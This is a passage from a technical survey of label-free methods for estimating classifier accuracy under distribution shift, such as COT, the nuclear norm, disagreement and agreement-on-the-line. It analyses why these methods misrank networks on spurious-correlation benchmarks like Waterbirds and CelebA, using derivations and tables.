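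Suppose the source is half cats and half dogs, and a network labels eight of ten target images as cats and two as dogs, each with 90% confidence. The error estimated from average confidence is 10%. COT assigns labels in the source proportions, five cats and five dogs, so three of the images predicted to be cats must be matched with a dog label. Each of these adds 0.9 to the total and each of the other seven images adds 0.1, so the estimated error is (2.7 + 0.7)/10, or 34%. If the target is also half dogs, at least 30% of the predictions are wrong, so COT's estimate is much better than the one from average confidence.

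When the mix of predicted labels matches the source mix, every image keeps its predicted label and COT gives the same estimate as average confidence. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, an earlier account of the method, warn that COT still underestimates the error of an over-confident network. When the mixes differ, COT's accuracy estimate is lower than average confidence. Each image assigned a label the network did not predict has an estimated error of at least 0.5, so the overall estimated error is at least half the pseudo-label shift, even for a badly calibrated network.

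That guarantee requires unchanged class proportions. If they change, Lu and colleagues subtract the distance between the source and target proportions from the bound. For waterbirds on land, that distance is 78 percentage points, while half the pseudo-label shift is at most 50 points, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

COTT counts the images whose cost reaches a threshold instead of averaging the costs, much as ATC does with confidence. It runs the pairing on the validation data and sets the threshold so that the share of images with costs at or above it equals the validation error. The estimated target error is the share of target images with costs at or above the same threshold. Lu and colleagues added this step because many images have costs near zero even when a network does badly, which pulls the average down.

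### Where they beat earlier methods

Lu and colleagues measured the mean absolute estimation error, in percentage points, on image and text datasets. These are some of their results, with the version of ATC that uses entropy:

| Target | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, damaged images | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, damaged images | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
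| ImageNet, damaged images | 10.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 27.6 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

Entity-30 and Nonliving-26 test a network on new subtypes of known classes, such as huskies when all the training dogs were golden retrievers. The images in each class change a great deal, but the class proportions stay the same, and COTT has the lowest error on both datasets. The table leaves out two similar datasets, Entity-13 and Living-17, because their published rows for new subtypes are identical for seven of the eight methods, probably because of a copying error.

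On CivilComments, COTT's estimation error was about twice ATC's. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a change in class proportions, which made COTT overestimate the classifier's error. They also tested milder changes by drawing new class proportions at random. COTT kept its lead on most datasets, but on damaged CIFAR-10 images its estimation error rose from 1.7 to 4.0 points, above ATC's 3.1. By their formula, the share of a typical CIFAR-10 class changed by about 4 percentage points, compared with 78 for the share of waterbirds in the Waterbirds target.

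### Why COT reverses the ranking on a one-class target

The reversal follows from the pairing step, although neither paper on COT works it out. Take a target that contains only waterbirds and a network that is almost certain of every prediction. Let a be its accuracy and s the share of waterbirds in the validation data. Every image is a waterbird, so a is also the share of images that the network labels "waterbird". If a is larger than s, the waterbird labels run out, and a − s of the images must take a landbird label at a cost of nearly 1. All the others cost almost nothing. If a is smaller than s, the surplus is on the landbird side. Either way,

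estimated accuracy = 1 − |a − s|.

The estimate peaks at 100% when a equals s. Beyond that point it loses one point for every point of accuracy the network gains. Waterbirds are 266 of the 1,199 validation images (22.2%), and blond people are 3,056 of the 19,867 validation faces (15.4%), which gives:

| True accuracy | COT estimate, waterbirds on land | COT estimate, blond men |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | 85% |
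| 45% | 77% | 70% |
| 60% | 62% | 55% |
| 75% | 47% | 40% |
| 90% | 32% | 25% |
| 100% | 22% | 15% |

If every network in the pool is more accurate than s, as is likely for both targets, the formula implies a ρ of −1. Yu and colleagues measured −0.960 on Waterbirds and −0.922 on CelebA.

The absolute errors can still be small. COT would estimate 65% accuracy for Kumar's network on waterbirds on land, where its actual accuracy is 57.3%. A user who checked COT on that network alone would find an error of about 8 points and might well trust COT to choose between networks.

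The derivation assumes complete certainty, which real networks lack, but the reversal also occurs without it. The five invented classifiers used earlier to compare DoC and ATC had average confidences of about 80%. If the target consists of waterbirds on misleading backgrounds and COT uses the 22.2% share, its estimates rank all five in reverse order of accuracy. The most accurate classifier (84%) gets an estimate of 44%, and the least accurate (16%) gets 83%.

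COTT has the same problem, because a surplus image has a transport cost of nearly 1, which is above almost any threshold. Some images with small transport costs also exceed the threshold, and their number varies from network to network. That may be why COTT's correlations are a little weaker, at −0.883 and −0.825.

The estimate is wrong only because of the substituted proportions. On a one-class target, the true pseudo-label shift is 1 − a, which is the error rate. If COT used a label distribution containing only waterbirds, it would estimate the accuracy of a fully certain network exactly.

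COT's strong reversal on CheXpert (−0.786) suggests that the target's 661 X-rays belong to the rarer class. If they came from a class that makes up most of the validation data, the formula would rank networks correctly up to a high accuracy.

### Scores that reward varied predictions

Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, noticed that networks tend to put badly damaged photographs into only a few classes. They measured how evenly predictions were spread over the classes, which they call dispersity. For each of four ImageNet networks, dispersity had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy across the damaged test sets. They wanted a score that captures both dispersity and confidence.

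They chose the nuclear norm. It starts from the prediction matrix P, which has one row of probabilities for each of n images and one column for each of k classes. The norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in different directions. Dividing by its largest possible value makes test sets of different sizes comparable:

score = ‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) · n).

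This worked very well for a fixed network across many targets. The average R² with accuracy was 0.979 on ImageNet, compared with 0.924 for ATC. On a task with 200 bird species, it was 0.989, compared with 0.727 for ATC.

With two classes the score has a simple form, which is a separate derivation from theirs. If p is the probability of "waterbird" for an image, then

score² = ½ − (mean of p(1 − p)) + (standard deviation of p).

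The middle term shrinks as the network becomes more confident. The last term measures variety, so on a one-class target it rewards mistakes. For fully certain predictions,

score = (√a + √(1 − a)) / √2.

This rises from 0.97 at 25% accuracy to 1 at 50%, then falls to 0.97 at 75%, 0.89 at 90% and 0.71 at 100%. Swapping the two columns of P leaves the norm unchanged, so a network that is right 30% of the time can get the same score as one that is right 70% of the time.

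The dispersion score behaves similarly. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, sort the target images into clusters by predicted class and compute

score = ln[Σ m_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² / (k − 1)],

where m_j is the number of images in cluster j, μ_j is the cluster's centre in the network's internal features, and μ is the centre of all the images. With two clusters whose centres lie a distance d apart, this reduces to ln[n · a(1 − a) · d²]. For a given d it also peaks at 50% accuracy. A perfect network would leave one cluster empty and score minus infinity.

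Xie and colleagues motivate the score with an upper limit on the error of the best possible classifier,

2P₁P₂ / (1 + P₁P₂Δ),

where P₁ and P₂ are the class shares and Δ is the distance between the classes. The limit falls as Δ grows, but only if both classes are present. On a one-class target P₁P₂ is zero, so the limit is zero whatever the distance.

The peak at 50% fits the benchmark's modest positive correlations. Yang and colleagues' three Waterbirds networks correctly classified 67.0%, 49.4% and 26.5% of waterbirds on land. If every prediction were fully confident, the nuclear norm would rank the middle network first, the best second and the worst last, for a ρ of 0.5. Yu and colleagues measured 0.449 for the nuclear norm and 0.475 for the dispersion score. COT would rank the same three networks from worst to best. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, and differences in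 confidence or in d could change the order.

On CelebA, most ERM networks get fewer than half of the blond men right, so both scores should rise with accuracy, as they did (0.498 and 0.602). They would stop rising with accuracy if someone added a good network to the pool, because Group DRO's 88.9% accuracy on CelebA's worst group corresponds to a nuclear norm of 0.90, while ERM's 46.9% corresponds to almost exactly 1. The dispersion score's 0.782 on CheXpert could have the same cause, since Yang and colleagues measured 41.7% accuracy on that dataset's worst group.

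*Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, which introduced the nuclear norm score, acknowledges that the score implicitly assumes class proportions don't change strongly. On ImageNet test sets with uneven classes, the score worked when the rarest class had at least 0.4 times as many images as the most common one, and became unreliable when that ratio was 0.2 or lower. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, found the same for a version of COT that assumes equal class shares, while average confidence and DoC remained reliable at every level of imbalance tested.

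When classes are uneven in size, an adjusted version of the nuclear norm divides by a smaller maximum that counts mainly the common classes. This adjustment improved accuracy estimates for one network across ImageNet test sets, but it does not change the ranking of networks in a pool if they all have the same divisor.

The dispersion score did well when Xie and colleagues tested it on data where the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. But they were predicting balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, and the data still included every class.

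### Label proportions or the background?

COT's formula contains no background and no gender. Applied to each Waterbirds group separately, with Kumar's accuracies and fully certain predictions, it gives:

| Target | True accuracy | COT estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 78% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 29% |
| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 65% |

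The largest error by far is on waterbirds on water, where the background helps the network. COT would also rank networks in reverse on that group. The reversal occurs because the target is filled with a class that was rare in the source, and it would also occur in a dataset with no spurious attribute.

Yu and colleagues concede the point about class proportions only for COT and COTT, not for the nuclear norm or the dispersion score. One of their experiments used single PACS categories, which have no strong spurious correlation. The formula predicts a reversal in this setting, so including COT would have tested the explanation directly.

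The weakness still matters in practice under subpopulation shift, because a change in group shares usually changes the class shares too. If blond men grew to 30% of a CelebA target and the other groups kept their relative proportions, blond people would go from 15% to 40% of the faces. COT would then use badly wrong class proportions because of the change in the share of blond people, whatever their gender.

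A fairer test would use a target set with both classes in the validation proportions, where every bird appears on the background typical of the other class. The Waterbirds test set already includes 642 waterbirds on land and 2,255 landbirds on water. Waterbirds make up 22.2% of these images, the same share as in the validation set, so an experimenter would only have to drop the other half of the test images.

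If the network were certain of every prediction, COT's estimated number of errors on this target would be the difference between the number of landbirds labelled as waterbirds and the number of waterbirds labelled as landbirds. The true number of errors is their sum. At Kumar's accuracies, about 501 landbirds and 274 waterbirds would be mislabelled, so COT would estimate an accuracy of 92% when the true accuracy is 73%. The spurious attribute matters here because a network that follows the background makes both kinds of mistake, and they largely cancel in the label counts.

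The ranking should mostly recover. If each network had the same error rate in both groups, COT's estimated error would be 0.56 times the true error, so the networks would stay in the same order. The nuclear norm and the dispersion score should do worse, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds. Equal error rates would therefore move the predicted mix closer to half and half, and both scores would tend to rise as accuracy falls.

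ODP-Bench's other two-class datasets, CivilComments and Camelyon17, have both classes in the target, and the methods had mixed results on them. On CivilComments, the nuclear norm and the dispersion score had correlations of −0.779 and −0.850, as expected if toxic comments are a small minority. COTT's correlation was 0.537 but COT's was −0.350, so having both classes present doesn't guarantee that COT ranks correctly. On Camelyon17, where networks look for tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, all four methods scored between 0.632 and 0.796, well above ATC's 0.296. The gap was similar when Deng and colleagues tested 45 models on Camelyon17, where the nuclear norm scored 0.772 and their version of COT scored 0.682, against 0.111 for ATC. Label counts can therefore reveal errors that confidence-based estimates miss on a two-class task, but neither dataset isolates the effect of a misleading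 background as the Waterbirds test would.

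## Estimates based on agreement between models, stable predictions and accuracy trends

If two classifiers disagree on an image, we know without a label that at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, both may have made the same mistake. If each has an error rate e, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to 2e, when they never err on the same image. An estimate based on agreement therefore has to assume something about how much their mistakes overlap.

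### Disagreement equality

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that ordinary networks usually end up near the middle of this range. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same images and changed only the random starting weights or the order of the images. The two networks disagreed on about as many test images as each got wrong. They call this the generalisation disagreement equality:

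E[disagreement between h and h′] = E[test error of h],

where h and h′ are two networks from the same training procedure and the averages run over its random choices. For ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement 30.7% when only the starting weights differed. When the two networks also had separate training images, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. Disagreement even followed the small changes in error that came from altering a network's width, depth or batch size.

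The equality follows if the ensemble, meaning a large collection of networks trained in the same way, is calibrated. Let q be the share of these networks that predict "waterbird" for a given image. Calibration means that among the images with q = 0.8, 80% are waterbirds. For images with a given q, two networks drawn at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). A random network misclassifies the waterbirds, which are a share q of these images, with probability 1 − q, and the landbirds, which are a share 1 − q, with probability q, so its error is also 2q(1 − q). Disagreement and error match at every q, so they match overall. For an ensemble that is only roughly calibrated, Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error is at most the ensemble's calibration error, summed over classes. In the first CIFAR-10 example, the gap was 0.030 and the bound was 0.098.

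Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that the average disagreement is the error predicted from the ensemble's own votes. An agreement estimate is therefore similar to average confidence, but uses vote shares in place of a single network's probabilities, and it fails in the same way when the votes are over-confident. They also object that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on the target requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this objection in the final version of their paper.

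Kirsch and Gal trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration error grew as they included images with more disagreement, and it was larger on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement seems to carry more information than the calibration argument can explain. On PACS, Jiang and colleagues found that the equality held approximately for pretrained networks between most pairs of visual styles, but failed from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches and from sketches to photographs.

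### Mistakes that two classifiers share

With two classes, the effect of shared mistakes has an exact form, which is a separate derivation from those papers. Let c be the share of images that both classifiers get wrong. They disagree on 2(e − c) of the images, so taking their agreement as an accuracy estimate gives

estimation error = 2c − e.

The accuracy estimate is right when each classifier shares exactly half of its mistakes with the other. It is too low if they share fewer and too high if they share more.

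A spurious attribute makes models share more of their mistakes. Suppose that two networks both classify the same half of the waterbirds on land by background, and err independently on 10% of the other half. On the first half, they always agree and are always wrong. On the second half, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. They therefore agree on 91% of the group, but each is right on only 45%. About 92% of each network's mistakes are shared, and using the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate makes it 46 points too high.

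This problem would be hard to detect from the source data. On birds whose background fits, the same two networks are right 95% of the time and again agree on 91%, so agreement underestimates accuracy by 4 points. If the background fits for 95% of the source birds, accuracy on the whole source is 92.5% and agreement is 91%. The large error on the minority group and the small one on the majority nearly cancel, as they do for estimates based on confidence.

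Agreement is more informative when the networks rely on the background to different degrees. Suppose one network follows the background on 30% of the images and the other on 70%, including the first network's 30%, with the same independent errors elsewhere. They agree on 91% of the birds with a matching background but on only 59% of the waterbirds on land. Their accuracies on waterbirds on land are 63% and 27%, so agreement still overestimates the average, but only by 14 points. Two random seeds of one training recipe are unlikely to differ this much in how they use the background, which is one reason some later methods train a second model to disagree with the first.

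### Agreement-on-the-line

Disagreement equality uses the raw agreement rate. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, instead use the way agreement changes between source and target. They start from a regularity that Miller and colleagues had reported in 2021 under the name accuracy-on-the-line. If one plots many models by source and target accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line, provided that both axes use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line is

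Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Anyone who knew a and b could read off a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting them takes target labels. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rates of pairs of networks, which take no labels, lie on nearly the same line whenever the accuracies lie on one. Their simpler method, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. For every pair of networks in a pool, measure the agreement rate on the source and on the target.
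2. Convert these rates to probits and fit a straight line by least squares, which gives a and b.
3. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled source data.
4. Put that accuracy into the equation above.

For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had slope a = 0.870 and intercept b = −0.239. A network with 90% source accuracy has a probit of 1.28, so its estimated target probit is 0.876, which corresponds to an estimated target accuracy of 81%. The true accuracy line (a = 0.834, b = −0.228) gives 80%.

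A second version, ALine-D, also uses each pair's own agreement on the target. Write z for a probit. Subtracting the agreement line from the average of two accuracy lines removes b and leaves

½[z(target acc. of h) + z(target acc. of h′)] = z(target agreement) + a · {½[z(source acc. of h) + z(source acc. of h′)] − z(source agreement)}.

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without target labels. Each pair of networks gives one equation, and with at least three networks, a least-squares fit estimates the target accuracy of each.

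Baek and colleagues tested this on more than 20 benchmarks, mostly with 150 or more networks each. The last three columns of the table are mean absolute estimation errors in percentage points.

| Target | R² of accuracy line | R² of agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
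| fMoW, satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The method needs a pool of models, but saved checkpoints from a single training run can serve as the pool. The models have to be neural networks, because agreement between random forests, kernel methods and other older classifiers falls on a line with a different slope. The accuracies also have to lie on a line. Baek and colleagues propose testing this by checking whether the agreements do, and they regard this check as the method's main advantage over ATC and other methods. They add that ALine-D beats earlier methods even when the accuracies don't lie on a line. That is true for Camelyon17, but on iWildCam average confidence did slightly better, with an error of 4.5 points.

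The check is based on experience with those benchmarks, and it can fail when networks share a shortcut. Suppose all the networks in a pool follow the background on the same half of the images and differ only in how often they err on the other half. Any two of them then agree equally often whether or not the background matches the bird, so their agreement rates on source and target are identical and the points lie exactly on the line with a = 1 and b = 0. Both versions of ALine therefore estimate the same accuracy on target as on source. A network that errs on 10% of the other half would get an estimate of 92.5% on waterbirds on land, where its accuracy is 45%. The ranking would still be correct, because a network that errs less on that half is better on both source and target. In practice the ranking is also unreliable. Agreement had a low ρ on Waterbirds and CelebA, presumably because the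 networks in ODP-Bench differ in how much they use the attribute.

### Predictions that stay the same when the image changes

Neighbourhood invariance (NI), one of the methods that Yu and colleagues tested, compares a network with itself. In its simplest form it is

NI = average over images x and altered copies x′ of [1 if the predictions for x and x′ match, otherwise 0].

Estimates from stable predictions are based on the idea that a prediction which changes after a trivial alteration was close to the class boundary and is more likely to be wrong. But a forest background is still recognisable after the photograph is mirrored or its colours are shifted a little, so if the forest caused the mistake, the network will repeat it on every copy.

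The five invented classifiers from the comparison of DoC and ATC can put numbers on this. Suppose that each alteration changes the bird's contribution to the output by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, half as much as that contribution varies between birds, and leaves the background's contribution alone. On birds with a misleading background, this gives:

| Strength of background | True accuracy | Predictions that stay the same |
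|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 90% |
| 1 | 69% | 87% |
| 2 | 50% | 85% |
| 3 | 31% | 87% |
| 4 | 16% | 90% |

The classifier that ignores the background and the one that relies on it most get the same score. Stability depends only on how far the output is from zero, and a strong background pushes the output far to the wrong side. Among networks with less than 50% accuracy, the worse ones look more stable. This fits NI's scores in ODP-Bench, which were close to zero on both Waterbirds and CelebA, although the calculation can't establish anything certain about those networks.

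Some alterations could make NI misleading. When Kumar blurred the Waterbirds training images, most predictions changed for birds on the unusual background, but few changed for the others. A network trained to convergence classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, so most of the predictions that changed must have been correct before the blur. With blurred copies, NI would therefore count correct predictions on the minority groups as unstable and mistakes caused by the background as stable.

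### Majority and minority accuracy lie on a curve

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested whether accuracy-on-the-line holds under subpopulation shift. For each of six datasets, they trained 500 models by ERM, one for every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. In their general design, the source data is 90% one subpopulation and 10% another, and the target data is half each, but the actual shares varied. In Waterbirds, 80% of waterbirds were on water and 80% of landbirds on land. In MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, 88% of cats were indoors and 88% of dogs outdoors.

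Their subpopulations are attribute values, not groups in the sense used so far. The Waterbirds "minority" is every bird on a land background, including landbirds, which the background helps the model classify. Accuracy on this minority may therefore fall less steeply than accuracy on waterbirds on land.

Plotting majority accuracy against minority accuracy gave a narrow curve, which Liang and colleagues call a moon shape. On the three datasets with a spurious correlation (MetaShift, Waterbirds and a subset of CIFAR-10), the curve bent strongly. Over part of it, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy, and past a turning point the two accuracies rose together. The curve stayed bent on probit axes, so changing the scale does not turn it into the Miller line. On the three datasets where one subpopulation was rare but carried no information about the label,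 the bend was slight, and probit axes straightened it.

The points need not fall on such a curve. Choosing between two models at random for each test example would give accuracies on the straight line between theirs, but the trained models stayed well away from those lines. The curve persisted at each training length, in networks trained from scratch, and on MetaShift with group DRO and two other methods meant to resist distribution shift. A test on PACS with three equally common styles also gave a curved surface, so the curvature doesn't require subpopulations of unequal size.

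To test whether the correlation causes the bend, Liang and colleagues varied its strength across training sets of birds, planes, cars and horses from CIFAR-10. The label was whether the object moves by air or by land, and the attribute was whether it is an animal or a vehicle. Every training set had 10,000 images, with 5,000 of each class, 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. Only the pairing of class and attribute changed. The curve bent more as the pairing grew stronger. This is good evidence that the correlation helps cause the bend, at least in one small dataset.

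Their theoretical explanation is weaker. They prove that the accuracy gap between the two subpopulations is

gap = [P(Y=1)P(Y=0) / (P(Z=1)P(Z=0))] · |π₁ − π₀| · |TPR − TNR|.

Here Y is the class and Z the subpopulation, π₁ and π₀ are the shares of each class that belong to the majority subpopulation, and TPR and TNR are the classifier's accuracies on the two classes. The gap grows with |π₁ − π₀|, which measures the correlation. But the proof assumes that an image doesn't depend on the subpopulation once the class is known. In Waterbirds, that would mean the background isn't visible in the image. The formula therefore covers only the part of the gap caused by the subpopulations' different class mixes. It gives zero for any classifier that is equally accurate on both classes, however much the classifier uses the background.

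Liang and colleagues also compared accuracy with agreement, using 500 random pairs of models per dataset. The two curves nearly coincided when there was no spurious correlation, but when there was one, the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so an agreement-based method would systematically overestimate accuracy. They plot the gap as smoothed curves and don't report an average error. They attribute it to models of all quality levels picking up the same correlation to some extent and so making similar mistakes, which is the mechanism in the example with 91% agreement and 45% accuracy.

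### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

The five invented classifiers give a numerical case of a reversal. In the source, the background fits for 95% of the birds.

| Strength of background | Source accuracy | Accuracy when the background misleads half the birds | Accuracy when it misleads all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 81.2% | 69.1% |
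| 2 | 95.3% | 73.9% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 65.1% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 95.7% | 57.9% | 15.9% |

Source accuracy rises almost to the end while target accuracy falls, and ρ between the two is −0.9 on both targets. Choosing the classifier with the best validation accuracy would mean picking strength 3, which gets 31% on the exceptions, although another classifier gets 84%. The same pattern can occur in real networks. On CelebA, group DRO was slightly less accurate than ERM on all faces but far more accurate on the worst group.

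Accuracy on the whole target can rise even when minority accuracy falls. In the general design of Liang and colleagues, if minority accuracy falls by half a point for every point gained on the majority, source accuracy rises by 0.85 points and accuracy on the half-and-half target rises by 0.25, so the trend still looks positive. If minority accuracy falls by three points instead, source accuracy rises by 0.6 points and target accuracy falls by 1. The trend on the half-and-half target reverses only when the minority loses between one and nine points for every point gained on the majority. On a target made up only of the minority, any loss below nine points reverses it.

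Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such reversals because earlier surveys had reported none. In their main test, on Camelyon17, they took ten DenseNet networks that differed only in their random seed, froze the features, and retrained the last layer for one to ten epochs with ten seeds each. Within nearly every network, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose. The effect was small with ERM alone. It was much clearer when they trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a wider range of models.

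They then reproduced the earlier finding from their own data. When they kept only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band, with similar source accuracies but very different target accuracies. Training every model for a fixed time, or keeping only those with the best validation accuracy, would hide the reversal in this way.

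Four of five further datasets showed some inverse pattern, though in one, a set of yearbook portraits, it was limited to a small trade-off among the best models. Waterbirds showed the pattern clearly. Teney and colleagues recorded accuracy at every epoch for five training methods with ten seeds each, both for a fully trained ResNet-50 and for a linear classifier on frozen features. The epoch with the best source accuracy was typically a poor choice for the target. The Waterbirds correlation is reversed in the worst group, whose accuracy they name as the standard measure, but not in the test split as a whole, contrary to their description.

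Their theory uses linear regression with two kinds of features. Invariant features relate to the outcome in the same way everywhere, while spurious features follow the outcome with different amounts of noise in the source and target. Adding a spurious feature always lowers the loss on the source, but it raises the loss on the target if the noise changes enough. A reversal can therefore occur when an attribute becomes much less reliable, even if its correlation with the outcome doesn't change sign.

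### Noisy labels

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the correlation between source and target accuracy can also reverse when networks memorise wrong labels. Their larger experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site. In 90% of the training images the region of the world went with the label, and they corrupted the labels with probability 0.5. They trained about 400 networks of varying architecture, width and regularisation. Among the networks that fitted every noisy label, source and target accuracy were inversely correlated. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive when training stopped before the network had fitted all the noise. Without the link between region and label, training on noisy labels gave almost no correlation. In a smaller test on coloured handwritten digits, the correlation also turned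 from positive to negative as the label noise grew.

The explanation is that features which truly determine the class can't account for a wrong label. To fit it, a network has to put weight on nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. These weights do little harm on the source but make the network sensitive to any shift in those features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a bound for linear classifiers. Let K be the number of nuisance features in use, with weights between τ and M in size, and let C be the largest positive output. If the target shifts each of these features by a random amount with spread σ, and by γ on average against the weights, a correct positive prediction becomes wrong with probability at least

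1 − exp[−K(τγ − C/K)² / (2σ²M²)],

as long as C is at most Kτγ. With τ = M = 1, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and C = 10, the bound is 22% for 50 nuisance features and 99% for 100. More training data brings more wrong labels to memorise, so in their simulations target accuracy fell as the dataset grew, while source accuracy went on rising.

Those simulations are close to a worst case, because Sanyal and colleagues constructed the shift from the weights of the classifier under test so that it always opposed them. When they made the shift less opposed to the weights, the correlation became less negative and eventually turned positive.

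They conclude that a spurious correlation without label noise isn't enough for a reversal. This seems to contradict the Waterbirds results of Teney and colleagues, but the two studies use different targets. The satellite target was the dataset's ordinary test set, which lacks the artificial link between region and label. In the worst group of Waterbirds, the background always indicates the wrong label. Their conclusion that there is no reversal probably holds when an attribute stops being informative in the target, but not when it becomes misleading.

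### Where straight lines hold

Rising trends are still common. Baek and colleagues found that a straight line explained at least 97% of the variance in target accuracy for each of the six targets they classed as strongly correlated, across many unrelated architectures. In a large study of transfer learning that Teney and colleagues discuss, Wenzel and colleagues found a clear linear trend on only some datasets, but no case in which more accurate models were less robust.

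Mania and Sra, as summarised by Teney and colleagues, derive the straight line from two conditions. Each example must be about as likely in the target as in the source, and a less accurate model must seldom be right where a more accurate one is wrong. A repeated collection of ImageNet photographs plausibly meets both. The Waterbirds target fails the first condition because waterbirds on land are rare in the training data but make up all of the target. It fails the second because, among the invented classifiers, the one with 84% source accuracy is right on 84% of the exceptions, while the one with 96% source accuracy is right on only 31%. So on at least 53% of the exceptions, the less accurate classifier is right and the more accurate one is wrong.

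The direction of the trend also depends on how the models in a pool differ. Suppose that the invented classifiers all use a background strength of 3 but recognise birds increasingly well, so that the bird adds an average of 2, 3 or 4. Source accuracy then rises from 96.0% to 97.4% and 98.4%, and accuracy on the exceptions rises from 31% to 50% and 69%. In the table of reversals, which uses the same source and target, accuracy on the exceptions fell. The trend should rise when the networks in a pool differ mainly in how well they recognise the object, and fall when they differ mainly in how much they use the attribute. Most real pools mix the two kinds of difference, which may be why Liang and colleagues found a curve with a turning point.

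The choice of target matters just as much. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results on three versions of a coloured-digit dataset. Colour goes with the label at a strength of 90% in the first version and 80% in the second, and the relation is reversed at 90% in the third. Standard methods did well on the first two and badly on the third. Adding training data with a reversed relation brought the worst result much closer to the middle one, while adding more data with the usual relation did not. Testing only on the first two versions would have shown high accuracy everywhere, and networks that relied on colour would have looked as good as networks that used the digits' shapes.

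## Separating the rare group from the spurious attribute

The low scores on Waterbirds and CelebA could come from the rarity of the target group, from its misleading attribute, or from a target that contains only one class. Other tests change only some of these conditions.

### One category at a time in PACS

PACS contains images of seven kinds of object in four visual styles. Yu and colleagues trained networks on three styles and used the fourth as the target. They then repeated the ranking test on one object category at a time, which gives one-class targets without a strong spurious correlation. They included only the five methods suited to such targets. The single-category column gives the mean ρ over the seven categories, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

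| Method | PACS, all categories | PACS, single categories | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.71 | 0.79 (0.74 to 0.88) | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| DoC | 0.66 | 0.77 (0.67 to 0.83) | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| NI | 0.83 | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.85) | −0.19 | 0.03 |
| MaNo | 0.49 | 0.39 (0.28 to 0.51) | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Agreement | 0.91 | 0.86 (0.68 to 0.92) | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Averaged over the five methods, ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the seven PACS categories, with a mean of 0.73. This is almost the same as the 0.72 for PACS as a whole, while the same methods average 0.29 on Waterbirds and 0.28 on CelebA. So neither a one-class target nor a large increase in one class's share is enough by itself to make these methods fail. A PACS category makes up 14% of the images on average, about the same as blond people in CelebA, and both shares rise to 100% in the one-class targets.

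MaNo scored below 0.7 on every category, and it did slightly better on CelebA than on the average PACS category, so its low score on CelebA needs no special explanation. DoC did better on Waterbirds than on PACS. The poor ranking by ATC, NI and agreement on both worst groups, and by DoC on CelebA, still needs to be explained.

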